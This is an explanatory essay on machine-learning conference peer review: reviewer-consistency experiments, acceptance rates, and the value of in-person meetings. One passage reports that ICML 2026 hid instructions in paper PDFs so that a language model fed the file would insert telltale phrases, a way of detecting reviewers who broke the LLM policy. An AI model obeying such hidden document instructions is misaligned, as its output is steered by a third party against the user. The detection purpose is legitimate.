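# Should machine-learning conferences judge papers or gather people? The case for separating acceptance from talks and posters

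## What does a machine-learning conference do, and how does a paper get in?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that learn from data. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, while most other scientists use journals. The three largest general ones are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), each held once a year. Authors submit complete papers months ahead, other researchers review them, and the organisers accept roughly a quarter. An accepted paper enters the proceedings, the conference's permanent published record, and its authors normally present it at the meeting as a poster or a talk.

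Acceptance therefore does two things. It certifies the paper, meaning that employers, funders and readers take acceptance as a sign that experts judged the work good enough. It also gives the authors a place on the conference programme. Some researchers want to make these decisions separately, which is called decoupling. Under full decoupling, the conference would mainly gather people, and its organisers would recommend papers without deciding which ones count as published.

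An author whose paper is rejected loses a publication credential and often the trip to the conference too. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), Amato, Daescu and colleagues told universities that peer-reviewed conferences are the main outlet for computing research and rank equal to or above journals. They wrote for the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. Many people have to present something to get travel money, as the Microsoft researcher Jonathan Grudin observed in *Conferences, Community, and Technology* (2010).

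### What a conference is for

A conference certifies papers and disseminates them, making them available and known to others. The organisers also direct attention, because nobody can read five thousand accepted papers. They label a small share of the posters as spotlights and choose a still smaller share for talks, called orals. At ICML 2026, each oral had a 15-minute slot, with 12 minutes for speaking. A conference also lets people meet in the poster hall, workshops and corridors, and this is the only one of its functions that needs a building.

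Other lists are similar. *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) includes scientific advancement, dissemination and community building among the goals of AI conferences. Grudin sorted the goals into the production of research, the well-being of the group, and support for individual members, such as assistant professors who need tenure. He also pointed out that the goals conflict. For example, careful reviewing slows dissemination, and a high rejection rate makes acceptance worth more on a CV but keeps people off the programme.

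### From submission to poster

The three conferences run similar procedures. Under the 2026 rules in the *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026), authors submit an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text, plus references, appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The chairs may reject a paper without review (a "desk rejection") if it breaks the rules on format or anonymity. Until NeurIPS decides, authors may not submit the same work to another conference or journal that would publish it permanently.

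Reviewers state which papers they would like to read, and a matching system assigns the papers. Many reviewers are authors themselves. ICML's 2026 call for papers required a reviewer from each submission that had a qualified and available author. At NeurIPS, a reviewer grades each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives it an overall score from 1 to 6.

On that overall scale, 4 means "borderline accept" and 3 means "borderline reject", and the handbook describes papers with either score as technically solid. A reviewer can therefore think a paper is sound, meaning that its methods and evidence support its claims, and still vote against it because the evaluation seems too limited or the result seems to matter too little. This is relevant to the dispute about decoupling because the overall score combines soundness with significance, which is how much a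 paper matters to the field and is partly a forecast.

An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, then writes a first summary, or meta-review, telling the authors which points could change the outcome. NeurIPS began piloting this early summary in 2026. The authors may reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters but may not revise the paper. The reviewers and area chair discuss the replies, first with the authors, then among themselves.

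The area chair recommends a decision and does not have to follow the average score, but an area chair who overrules unanimous reviewers should give a justification as thorough as a full review. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program". Senior area chairs, who each oversee about ten area chairs, compare decisions across batches to keep the standard consistent. The program chairs, who run the whole process, settle the hard cases.

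Area chairs can depart from reviewers' ratings in either direction. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and often got them accepted. Others found serious faults after the authors had replied, and the chairs then rejected papers with high ratings. Some of those authors asked why they had no chance to answer. The program chairs replied that another round for everyone would have added weeks and disrupted the planning of the conference. A journal editor with no meeting to plan could have waited for the authors' answers.

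After a paper is accepted, its authors revise it in response to the reviewers' comments, with one extra page allowed, and submit a final version. NeurIPS publishes this version alongside the reviews, without the reviewers' names. At least one author must register to attend the meeting in person, and someone must present the paper at an official site. If nobody presents it, NeurIPS may revoke the publication. If a paper is rejected, its authors may still make it public on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviewing, but the site marks it as rejected and it does not count as a NeurIPS publication.

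### How the conference paper became the final version

In most sciences, researchers present work in progress at a conference and then publish it in a journal. Computer scientists in the United States largely stopped doing this in the 1980s and 1990s, and then had to persuade their universities that publishing at conferences was respectable. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman argued that it was in a 1999 Computing Research Association memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. They wrote that a conference paper reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article. They added that its authors could present it to their peers, and that four or five people evaluated it, compared with two or three at a journal. They conceded that conference papers had tight page limits and that authors had little time to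 polish them.

The memo called publication only an indirect measure of impact and advised committees to rely first on letters from people who knew the work. It also objected to counting journal articles against a threshold, an objection that applies equally to counting NeurIPS papers.

Grudin argued in *Technology, Conferences and Community* (2011) that speed cannot fully explain the shift, because neuroscience and physics also move quickly and kept their journals, as did computer scientists in Europe and Asia. His own explanation, set out in the 2010 essay, starts with word processors. By the early 1980s authors could produce presentable pages themselves, so organisers could print cheap proceedings in time for the meeting. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that ran many of the big conferences, printed more copies than attendees needed and sold the rest to libraries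 and by mail for years afterwards. This made conference papers permanent and easy to get, which had been the original purpose of journals. The society later discouraged authors from republishing conference papers as journal articles, and fewer did so.

Once conference papers stayed available after the meeting, everyone had a reason to be selective. Grudin reported that a forerunner of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, accepted 45% of submissions in 1982. CHI's median acceptance rate was 27% over its first 13 years and 22% over the next 13. At many American universities, computer scientists persuaded colleagues from other fields to give weight to papers from very selective conferences, and an acceptance rate of 25% was a convenient cutoff.

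This history is plausible, though it rests mostly on a comparison between continents and the record of one conference. Grudin's larger complaint was that conferences had taken over journals' job of assessing papers and neglected their communities. He contrasted them with the annual neuroscience meeting, which had 15,000 presentations and 30,000 participants and left judgments of quality to journals. Machine learning fits this complaint only in part. NeurIPS grew from 1,354 attendees in 2010 to about 26,000 registrants in 2025, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025), but it still rejects three papers in four.

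### What arXiv changed

When Patterson, Snyder and Ullman wrote, conference proceedings offered a quick way into print. Authors can now reach readers faster through arXiv, a free online archive that opened in 1991. They use it to post preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Moderators screen submissions for suitability but do not referee them. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) reports that arXiv holds over three million submissions and that computer science is the largest source of new ones.

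The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was on the board of ICLR and the advisory board of NeurIPS when he wrote *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (2020). He argued that conferences had once been important because they sped up the exchange of ideas, but that arXiv now did this much better. Their remaining roles, he wrote, were socialising and picking out work that deserved a talk, even if it was a year or two old.

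Authors still want their papers formally accepted, even when they can post them online themselves. Of the computer-science preprints that appeared between 2008 and 2017, 77% were eventually formally published, according to a study cited in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*. Those authors could already reach readers, so distribution alone hardly explains why they went through review. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) gives faster review and publication as one reason the field prefers conferences to journals. When the text is already online, the main thing an author gets sooner from a conference is formal acceptance. Even arXiv now relies on formal acceptance for some papers, since its computer-science section takes survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them.

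Preprints have also made double-blind review less anonymous. NeurIPS and ICML both let authors post a version under their own names while the anonymous one is under review, though NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for it. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at the 2021 meetings of ICML and EC, a conference on economics and computation. More than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing.

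### The present scale

Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICML and ICLR are now about as large, according to their fact sheets (ICML, 2026; ICLR, 2026).

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

These rates make reviewers look a little harsher than they are, because the totals include papers that never reached a decision. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many of them presumably after discouraging reviews. The chairs decided on the other 13,763 and accepted about 39% of them. A total of 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, or roughly four each.

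Nearly all accepted papers become posters. *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, a forum post by the user root (2025), gives the main-track split as 4,525 ordinary posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 4,515, 683 and 77 respectively. The official fact sheet lists 87 orals across all three tracks (main, datasets and position papers). About one in 280 main-track submissions earned a talk.

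Submissions for ICLR 2027 closed in September 2026, and the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) put them at 60,000 in a post on Mastodon, about three times the total for ICLR 2026. His figure is a round number, not an official count. He attached a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who wrote that the 2027 meeting had received more submissions than all earlier years of the conference combined. Papers on which no author is qualified to review add to the reviewing work without adding reviewers. The ICLR chairs wrote in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, where they also announced new limits, that much of the recent growth across the field comes from such papers.

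### Two directions of decoupling

Conferences have begun to loosen the tie between publishing and presenting. One way is to publish a paper without requiring a presentation. ICML made attendance optional in 2026, so an accepted paper could be published in the proceedings without being presented, provided that one of its authors registered for the virtual conference. These papers stayed eligible for awards and for the distinctions that used to come with an oral or spotlight presentation. That same year, NeurIPS kept its rule that it could revoke the publication of a paper that nobody presents.

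The other way is to present a paper that has already been accepted elsewhere. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 papers that journals had already accepted: 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. Their authors present them beside the ordinary conference papers in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris in December 2026. The journals review on a rolling schedule, so their referees don't have to meet a conference deadline. The track is still small, with less than 2% as many papers as the NeurIPS main track accepted a year earlier.

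Neither arrangement changes the decision to accept or reject a paper. ICML's chairs still make that decision before the authors choose whether to travel, and journal editors have already decided on the papers in the journal track.

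## How reliably do conferences tell better papers from worse ones?

The case for separating acceptance from talks and posters depends partly on how much we can learn about a paper from its acceptance. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and again in 2021 by giving the same papers to two independent committees and comparing their decisions. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) describes these experiments as the only direct measurements of how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper.

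### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the program chairs of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers and area chairs into two committees. They sent most submissions to one committee, but sent 166, about a tenth, to both. Price's blog post *the nips experiment* (2014) explains that the committees did not know which papers were duplicates. To treat authors fairly, the chairs accepted every duplicated paper that either committee wanted.

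The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Price therefore looked only at acceptances. The chairs had asked each committee to accept 22.5% of the papers, which is 37 or 38. With 43 split decisions, each committee must have accepted 21 or 22 papers that the other rejected. By this calculation, each committee rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted. The machine-learning researcher John Langford named this share "arbitrariness" in another blog post, *The NIPS experiment*.

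People often mistake the 57% for the overall disagreement rate, which was 26%. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (Sankaralingam, 2025) makes this mistake while arguing for decoupling. The 57% is probably too high even for what it does measure, because Price had to assume how many papers each committee accepted. His assumption implies about 75 acceptances across the two committees, but according to Huang there were 87. The other committee rejected the paper in 43 of those 87 cases, or 49%.

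The 2021 experiment was larger, with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of them. According to Huang, one committee accepted 206 papers, the other accepted 195, and both accepted only 99. So 50.6% of acceptances were for papers that the other committee did not accept. This share had hardly changed since 2014, although NeurIPS had about five times as many submissions.

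The table applies the 2021 rates to a conference with 1,000 submissions, where each committee accepts 227.

| Outcome per 1,000 submissions | Perfect agreement | NeurIPS 2021 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 227 | 112 | 52 |
| Only one committee accepts | 0 | 230 | 351 |
| Neither committee accepts | 773 | 658 | 597 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other turns down | 0% | 51% | 77% |

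The real committees were about a third of the way from random choice to perfect agreement. They also disagreed about some rejections. Of the 773 papers that one committee did not accept, the other accepted 115, or 15%. A committee choosing at random would have accepted 23% of them.

These figures slightly overstate how consistent the 2021 committees were. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers, and the 23% disagreement rate includes each of those as an agreement. Huang calculates that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

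### Why the committees disagreed

Someone from the chairs' side wrote in the comments on *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, that they had gone through the papers on which the two committees disagreed. They had found no case where the rejecting committee caught a fatal flaw that the accepting committee had missed. Most of the disagreements seemed to reflect the reviewers' opinions.

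If that is right, the committees disagreed more about significance than about soundness. This matters for proposals to publish every sound paper, because they need reviewers to agree on soundness. But an informal reply under a blog post is weak evidence. Both experiments compared overall decisions, so neither measured how often two committees would agree on soundness alone.

Discussion among reviewers did little to increase agreement between the two committees. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) point out in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that in 2021 the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards.

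Price offered a simple model that roughly fits the 2014 result. In it, every committee rejects the weaker half of submissions and flips a coin for each paper in the other half. With 1,000 submissions, each committee accepts about 250 papers and the two lists share about 125, so each committee rejects half of what the other accepts. Other mixtures also fit, such as one in which 6% of papers are certain acceptances, 25% are certain rejections, and the rest are left to chance. The experiment alone cannot show which mixture is closest to the truth.

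### Review scores and later citations

Later citations offer some evidence of how well reviewers judged the papers. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their citation counts seven years later and found no correlation among accepted papers. They also traced where the rejected papers had eventually appeared, and among those papers higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They advised the field to rely less on top conference papers when judging individual researchers, but warned against trying to remove subjective judgment from reviewing.

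*Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison for ICLR 2020. The rank correlation between scores and citation rates was 0.46 across all submissions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers. Tran and colleagues attributed most of the overall correlation to publicity, since high-scoring papers get into the conference and readers then notice them. But they collected the citations in July 2020, when many of the papers were less than a year old.

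Citations measure how much other researchers have used or mentioned a paper, which depends on the popularity of the topic and the fame of the authors as well as on the quality of the work. A flawed dataset may therefore become a standard reference while a correct proof interests few people. Looking only at accepted papers also makes any correlation between scores and citations harder to see, because most accepted papers have fairly high scores and the range is narrow.

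Among papers accepted to NeurIPS 2014, reviewers' scores did not usefully predict which ones other researchers would cite. This counts more heavily against reviewers' forecasts of significance than against their checks of soundness, because those forecasts are largely about a paper's influence on later research. It does not show that reviewers are bad at checking soundness.

### Evidence from ICLR up to 2027

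Both experiments predate the recent surge in submissions. No conference seems to have repeated them since, but ICLR publishes the scores of rejected papers, so researchers can estimate what a second committee would have done.

Huang estimated how often two committees would disagree about the 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. He separated score differences between papers from score differences between reviewers of the same paper, then simulated two new committees. They disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, depending on the year, with no robust trend even though submissions grew 24-fold. The true rate is probably somewhat higher. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% disagreement, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of papers. The public scores also date from after the discussion, when some reviewers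 have moved closer together after reading each other's opinions, and the method treats that convergence as if it reflected the paper's quality.

Arbuzov and colleagues avoided this problem by using scores from before or early in the discussion. They covered ICLR 2023 to 2027, including 40,458 papers whose 2027 reviews were public by early November 2026. (Even with the papers already withdrawn or rejected without review, that makes about 42,600, well below the 60,000 submissions that Hiemstra reported.)

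They model each review score as the paper's true quality plus a random error. The variance of the errors is *v* times the variance of quality across papers, so the correlation between two reviews of the same paper is 1/(1 + *v*). For 2027 they estimated *v* at 4.21, which gives a correlation of 0.19, down from 0.27 in 2023. Averaging reviews partly cancels the errors. If two panels of three reviewers score the same papers, the correlation between their average scores is 1/(1 + *v*/3), or 0.42.

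They then simulated conferences that accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings:

| Simulated result | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that were truly in the top 32% | 67.5% | 63.9% | 58.5% |
| Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again | 56.4% | 52.4% | 47.0% |
| Papers in the true top tenth that were rejected | 13% | 17% | 25% |

The decline up to 2025 happened because reviewers gave fewer high ratings, which left more papers bunched near the threshold. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, so careless reviewing does not explain the decline. Most of the drop from 2026 to 2027 came from changes in procedure. Papers had about three reviews instead of nearly four, and reviewers chose from four ratings instead of six.

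Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores, which agrees with Huang, so discussion may repair the damage. To test this, they simulated reviewers changing their scores in the usual ways but without learning anything new about the papers. For 2024, the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.17 to 0.27, but the share of selected papers that were truly in the top 32% fell from 62.8% to 59.6%. Reviewers can evidently agree more without choosing better papers. The simulation leaves out the corrections that authors make to reviewers' mistakes in real discussions. It also defines a paper's true quality as what its reviewers' judgments have in common, and the reviewers could all be wrong. Another experiment with two committees would settle much of this.

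### How the NeurIPS chairs handled difficult papers

Conference chairs know that scores are noisy, and they try to make decisions consistent across thousands of papers, which they call calibration. When reviewers at NeurIPS 2025 disagreed with each other or with the area chair, the program chairs often looked for a consensus between the area chair and the senior area chair. They also checked many outliers by hand but did not have time to check them all.

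NeurIPS gave several reasons why this was hard. The chairs had recruited more first-time area chairs than before. They had relied less on reviewers' stated preferences when assigning papers, because some people had been abusing the system, and the automatic matching probably introduced its own errors. Some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or remained critical in private discussion with the area chair.

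The program chairs were optimistic that their decisions had, on balance, met the standard of earlier years. They published a chart showing that decisions broadly followed the reviewers' scores, but it cannot show whether different reviewers would have given similar scores or whether different area chairs would have made the same exceptions. Those exceptions may make decisions less consistent. When Huang added random variation to the final decisions in the simulation of the 2021 experiment, disagreement rose from 21.9% to 25.7%, close to the real figure. This was an upper estimate of the area chairs' contribution because it treated every departure from the scores as chance, and an area chair who has read the paper carefully may have a good reason to depart from them.

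### Whose judgment does acceptance represent?

Employers and readers assume that acceptance reflects the judgment of human experts, but many reviewers now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. In 2026, ICML ran a randomised experiment on its rules for using LLMs in reviewing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies. One banned reviewers from using LLMs. The other let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

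Authors had agreed to the looser policy for 16,877 papers, and the organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these to the ban. They accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. In a second comparison, between reviewers who had read the same paper under different policies, average scores differed by 0.002.

These results show that the choice of policy made little difference on average, but not that the same papers would have got in under either policy, because the experiment never compared two final decisions on one paper. They also don't measure the effect of language models themselves, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Under the looser policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, and 14.8% had used a model to identify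 a paper's strengths or weaknesses. The real rates could be quite different, because only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 reviewers and area chairs answered, and the organisers had left out those they had already caught.

The organisers hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban. If a reviewer gave the file to a language model, the instructions directed it to include two particular phrases in its answer. The organisers then searched the reviews for those phrases. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of those papers. NeurIPS had rejected 11 papers in 2025 because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. Readers can't learn anything about a paper's quality from such a rejection.

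ICML 2026 gave area chairs no specific guidance on language models, and 75 of the 160 who answered a survey had used one. Of the 72 who described how, nearly half had used it to combine the reviewers' opinions. Someone who reads "accepted at ICML" on a CV cannot tell how much of the assessment came from a person. NeurIPS ran an experiment in 2026 on how reviewers use language models and how this affects their reviews.

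Language models might make decisions more repeatable. *APRES* (2026) reports that, in a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, committees of language models agreed with each other more than the human committees had. But the models could agree because they make the same mistakes, especially when both committees are runs of a single model.

### What this means for the cut-off

Some disagreement is reasonable. *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* argues that papers have different merits that appeal to different people, and that a committee's task is to put together a varied and stimulating programme. If two committees always chose the same papers, that would be a clear sign of groupthink. This is a good defence of how conferences choose talks, but a weaker one of certification, because an employer does not know which committee's tastes an author's paper happened to suit.

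Even a noisy selection can raise the average quality of the papers. In the simulated ICLR 2027, the typical accepted paper was better than 75% of those reviewed. The figure would have been 84% with perfect selection and 50% with random selection. Several acceptances are also more informative than one, because luck has probably evened out to some extent for someone with ten papers at these conferences. It can't have evened out for a doctoral student with only one acceptance or rejection.

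The decisions are least reliable near the cut-off, where there are many papers. In the 2027 simulation, 17% of papers had an average rating above the cut-off, and another 21% were exactly at it (with two 2s and a 3, for example). To accept 32%, the simulation had to fill almost half its places by drawing lots among the tied papers. Real area chairs would read the reviews and discuss the papers, but no experiment has shown how much better than chance they do with papers this close.

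More reviewing would help only slightly. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that going back to the 2026 number of reviews per paper would take reviewers roughly another 50 working years and raise the share of accepted papers that were truly in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%. The analysis by Beygelzimer and colleagues suggests that accepting fewer papers would make a conference more arbitrary.

Conferences might pick out the best papers more reliably if authors first ranked short summaries of other people's papers and only the leading papers went on to full review, as Arbuzov and colleagues propose. In their simulation, this procedure found 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 53% under ICLR's 2027 arrangements. However, they had to assume that an author reading a summary judges about as well as a reviewer reading the whole paper.

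Under the present procedure, conferences have fairly good grounds for rejecting the weakest papers, but much weaker grounds for accepting one paper and rejecting another with nearly the same reviews. If publication were separate from talks, conferences would still have to draw a line to choose talks, because slots are limited, but an author whose paper fell just below it would miss the talk and still be published.

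## What do people gain from the meeting itself?

ICML made attendance optional for authors in 2026, but more than 20,000 people still came to Seoul that July, according to the organisers' count reported by AIhub (2026), a website about AI research. They could have read the papers at home. If the meeting is valuable apart from the papers, a rejected author who stays away misses that value as well as the publication credit, and conferences have a reason to consider admitting people whose papers they would not accept.

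### The parts of a meeting

In a poster session, an author stands beside a large printed sheet and talks to whoever stops. One presenter's slot at ICML 2026 lasted two hours. A first-time attendee wrote in the blog post *ICML 2014* (2014) that people could "buttonhole the author" and ask about details missing from the paper. A reader at home can email the same questions, but the author may not answer, and the reader may not know what to ask until the two are talking.

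An invited talk gives one researcher time to explain a whole line of work. ICML had six in 2026. It scheduled an hour for Sham Kakade to discuss what people who train language models can learn from simple quadratic models, four times as long as an oral. Other speakers worked in fields such as economics and computational biology, which a machine-learning researcher might never read about otherwise. None of the speakers needed an accepted paper. A recording keeps most of the value of an invited talk, more than it does for anything else on the programme.

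Workshops are small meetings within the conference, each on one topic, such as climate change or the ways AI fails in biology. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 11–13 December 2026, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Many workshops invite papers under their own rules, so an author whose paper was rejected by the main conference may still have something to present. Reviewers considered the proposed workshops' speakers and logistics as well as the science, and the organisers then balanced the research areas. Acceptance rates differed between cities partly because the venues had different numbers of rooms.

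Tutorials are long lessons by specialists. ICML's tutorial chairs wrote that tutorials teach both background theory and the "dark-arts" of getting methods to work in practice. Papers often leave out this practical knowledge, since authors have little space for it and get little credit for describing failed attempts.

ICML 2026 had 12 socials, evening gatherings that registered attendees could join without signing up. Their subjects ranged from open-source research to chess, and one was about how to network at conferences. Much of the socialising happens outside the programme. *Report on the Future of Conferences* (2023) argues that unplanned conversations in person lead to ideas and partnerships that online tools support less well, though it presents this as opinion, without measurements. *Building connections* (2019) found that younger scholars at international, interdisciplinary conferences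 were more active than established ones in making new contacts.

Companies also come to recruit. ICML ran a careers site in 2026 and did not allow recruiting at socials, according to its *Call for Socials and Mentoring Forums*. Sponsors had booths instead, and Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) advertised one with demonstrations and question sessions, along with more than 130 accepted papers by its researchers. Recruiters can read a candidate's paper anywhere, but at a poster they can find out in ten minutes how well the candidate understands it.

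### Talks, posters and coffee breaks

ICML used to give every accepted paper a talk. As submissions grew, the organisers asked attendees in 2012 what they thought of the format, and ICML (2012) published 27 written comments. Three people wanted fewer talks and more posters, and one of them complained that many talks were lousy even when the paper was good. Four wanted every paper to have a talk, and one of these called it "absolutely essential" for both speakers and attendees. Another wanted all talks to be the same length, because reviewing was too noisy to show which accepted papers deserved more time. The comments are too few to show what most attendees wanted, but they show that people valued the formats for different reasons. A talk guarantees the speaker an audience and listeners only have to stay in the room, while a poster suits people who already have a question.

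The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan cared much less about either format. In *What Size Should NeurIPS Be?*, written after he had attended the 2016, 2017 and 2019 meetings, he recalled that senior researchers had advised him to skip talks, which he ignored at first but later agreed with. He argued that researchers who already know the field learn less from a talk and know more people they could be talking to instead. He thought this was why coffee breaks at conferences last much longer than it takes to drink coffee.

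In his view, people go to a conference to see others they meet only there. He joked that researchers from the San Francisco Bay Area travel halfway round the world to talk to people who live an hour's drive away. They could meet at home, but meetings are easier to arrange at a conference, and people also run into each other by chance. He therefore called papers, posters and talks "background noise", but still considered them critically important because they give people something to do when they have no plans or want a rest from socialising.

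This would explain why a large conference tends to stay large: people who can afford one trip a year go where everyone else is going. But Irpan noted that by 2019 a growing share of the people at NeurIPS worked in industry or were enthusiasts, and a doctoral student and a company's data scientist may want to meet different people. He tentatively suggested splitting NeurIPS into a research conference with restricted attendance and an open one beside it. Researchers would still submit papers to the first, so his proposal would keep selection.

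Irpan's essay is one person's impression, and it fits senior researchers best. He partly acknowledged this when he wrote that talks make sense early in a career. But some of what he describes can be measured, and economists and other social scientists have looked for the effects of conferences on citations and on who works with whom.

### The meeting that a hurricane cancelled

Comparing presented papers with rejected ones would prove little about the value of meeting, because organisers try to choose papers that will do well. The cancellation of the American Political Science Association's 2012 meeting allows a better comparison. The association was due to meet in New Orleans on 30 August, with close to 3,000 papers on its programme, but cancelled less than 48 hours beforehand as Hurricane Isaac approached. By then the organisers had chosen the papers, and most authors had presumably prepared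 their talks.

De Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, compared citations to the 2012 papers with citations to papers from the association's three previous meetings. Citations might have changed for other reasons, so they subtracted the change over the same period for papers from the Midwest Political Science Association's similar meeting, which went ahead as usual. Their data covered 29,142 papers.

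Within four years, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that the share would have been 5.7 percentage points higher, an increase of about 39%, if the meeting had taken place. After two years the gap was about three points. The estimates vary with the method. When they compared papers by the same author, the two-year gap rose to eight points, but a comparison of closely matched papers that did not adjust for author found no statistically clear effect. They also found no clear effect on the chance of reaching five citations within four years. It seems the meeting would have helped papers get a first citation more than it would have helped them become widely cited.

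The benefit went mainly to less established authors. It was clear for those outside the top ten institutions and those with no recent publications, and their extra citations did not come mostly from others at the meeting. De Leon and McQuillin therefore think feedback helped these authors improve or finish their drafts, an effect they call maturation. For authors with stronger records, the clearest gain was in citations from people in the same session, which suggests that presenting advertised the paper.

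Machine-learning authors would probably gain less from this kind of feedback. The political scientists were presenting drafts, and each session had a discussant assigned to comment on them. At NeurIPS, authors submit the final version before they present their posters, so a good suggestion there comes too late for the published paper, though it can still improve a later preprint or the next project. Workshops are closer to the political science model when authors bring unfinished work.

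The same cancellation also affected who worked together. In *Lost in the Storm* (2018), Campos, Leon and McQuillin followed 17,467 academics and checked whether they later wrote papers with other people from the same meeting. The cancellation reduced a person's chance of doing so by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. A simpler calculation found 76 fewer pairs of collaborators than expected. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports 548 joint papers instead of an expected 624, though Campos and colleagues were counting pairs of people.

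The partnerships missing after the cancelled meeting were mostly between people at different institutions who worked on related subjects. Sharing a session made no detectable difference, which fits Irpan's view that people meet outside the talks. Papers by pairs from a meeting that took place appeared in journals ranked about five places higher, on average, than papers by pairs from the cancelled meeting.

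But Campos and colleagues found no clear change in how many papers people published overall. Those who missed the meeting may have worked with someone else instead. If so, conferences may help people find better-matched collaborators, a benefit that publication counts would not show.

The cancellation also stopped the job interviews that universities normally held at the meeting. The same proportion of candidates found academic posts in that year's job market as in the years before and after. This is weak evidence that the interviews were unnecessary, because universities with vacancies would have hired someone anyway, perhaps someone less suitable.

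Both studies depend on one storm in one discipline, so anything else unusual about the 2012 meeting could distort both. The researchers investigated one possibility, a petition to boycott the meeting that more than a thousand academics had signed because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages. They found no sign that the signatories had moved to the Midwest meeting instead, or that their publication records differed from those of other participants.

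### Timetable clashes at computing conferences

Political scientists in 2012 often could not read a paper until its author presented it. De Leon and McQuillin searched Google Scholar two years after the 2012 meetings and found only 27% of the papers in their study. Machine-learning papers are nearly always online before the conference, so a presentation might add little. *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested this at 25 computer science conferences from 2013 to 2020, where the papers were final and available online.

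Attendees at these conferences used an app called Confer, which built each person a timetable from the papers they marked as interesting. Sometimes two marked papers were presented at the same time, so the attendee could see only one of the talks but could read both papers equally easily. Teplitskiy and colleagues checked which papers each of 2,481 users later cited.

They modelled the probability that a person cites a paper as *τ*/(*c* + 1), plus one term for the paper and another for the person, where *c* is the number of other marked papers in the same slot and *τ* is the effect of being free to see the talk. With one clash, each paper gets half of *τ*, since the person can attend only one of the two talks. The other two terms account for some papers attracting more citations and some people citing more.

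A user who had no chance of seeing the talk had a 2.4% probability of citing a marked paper within two years. A free slot raised this to 3.9%. The talks also raised the probability of citing an unmarked paper in the same session as a marked one, from 0.4% to 0.9%, presumably because people stayed in their seats. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that 30.5% of the citations the talks produced came from these unplanned discoveries.

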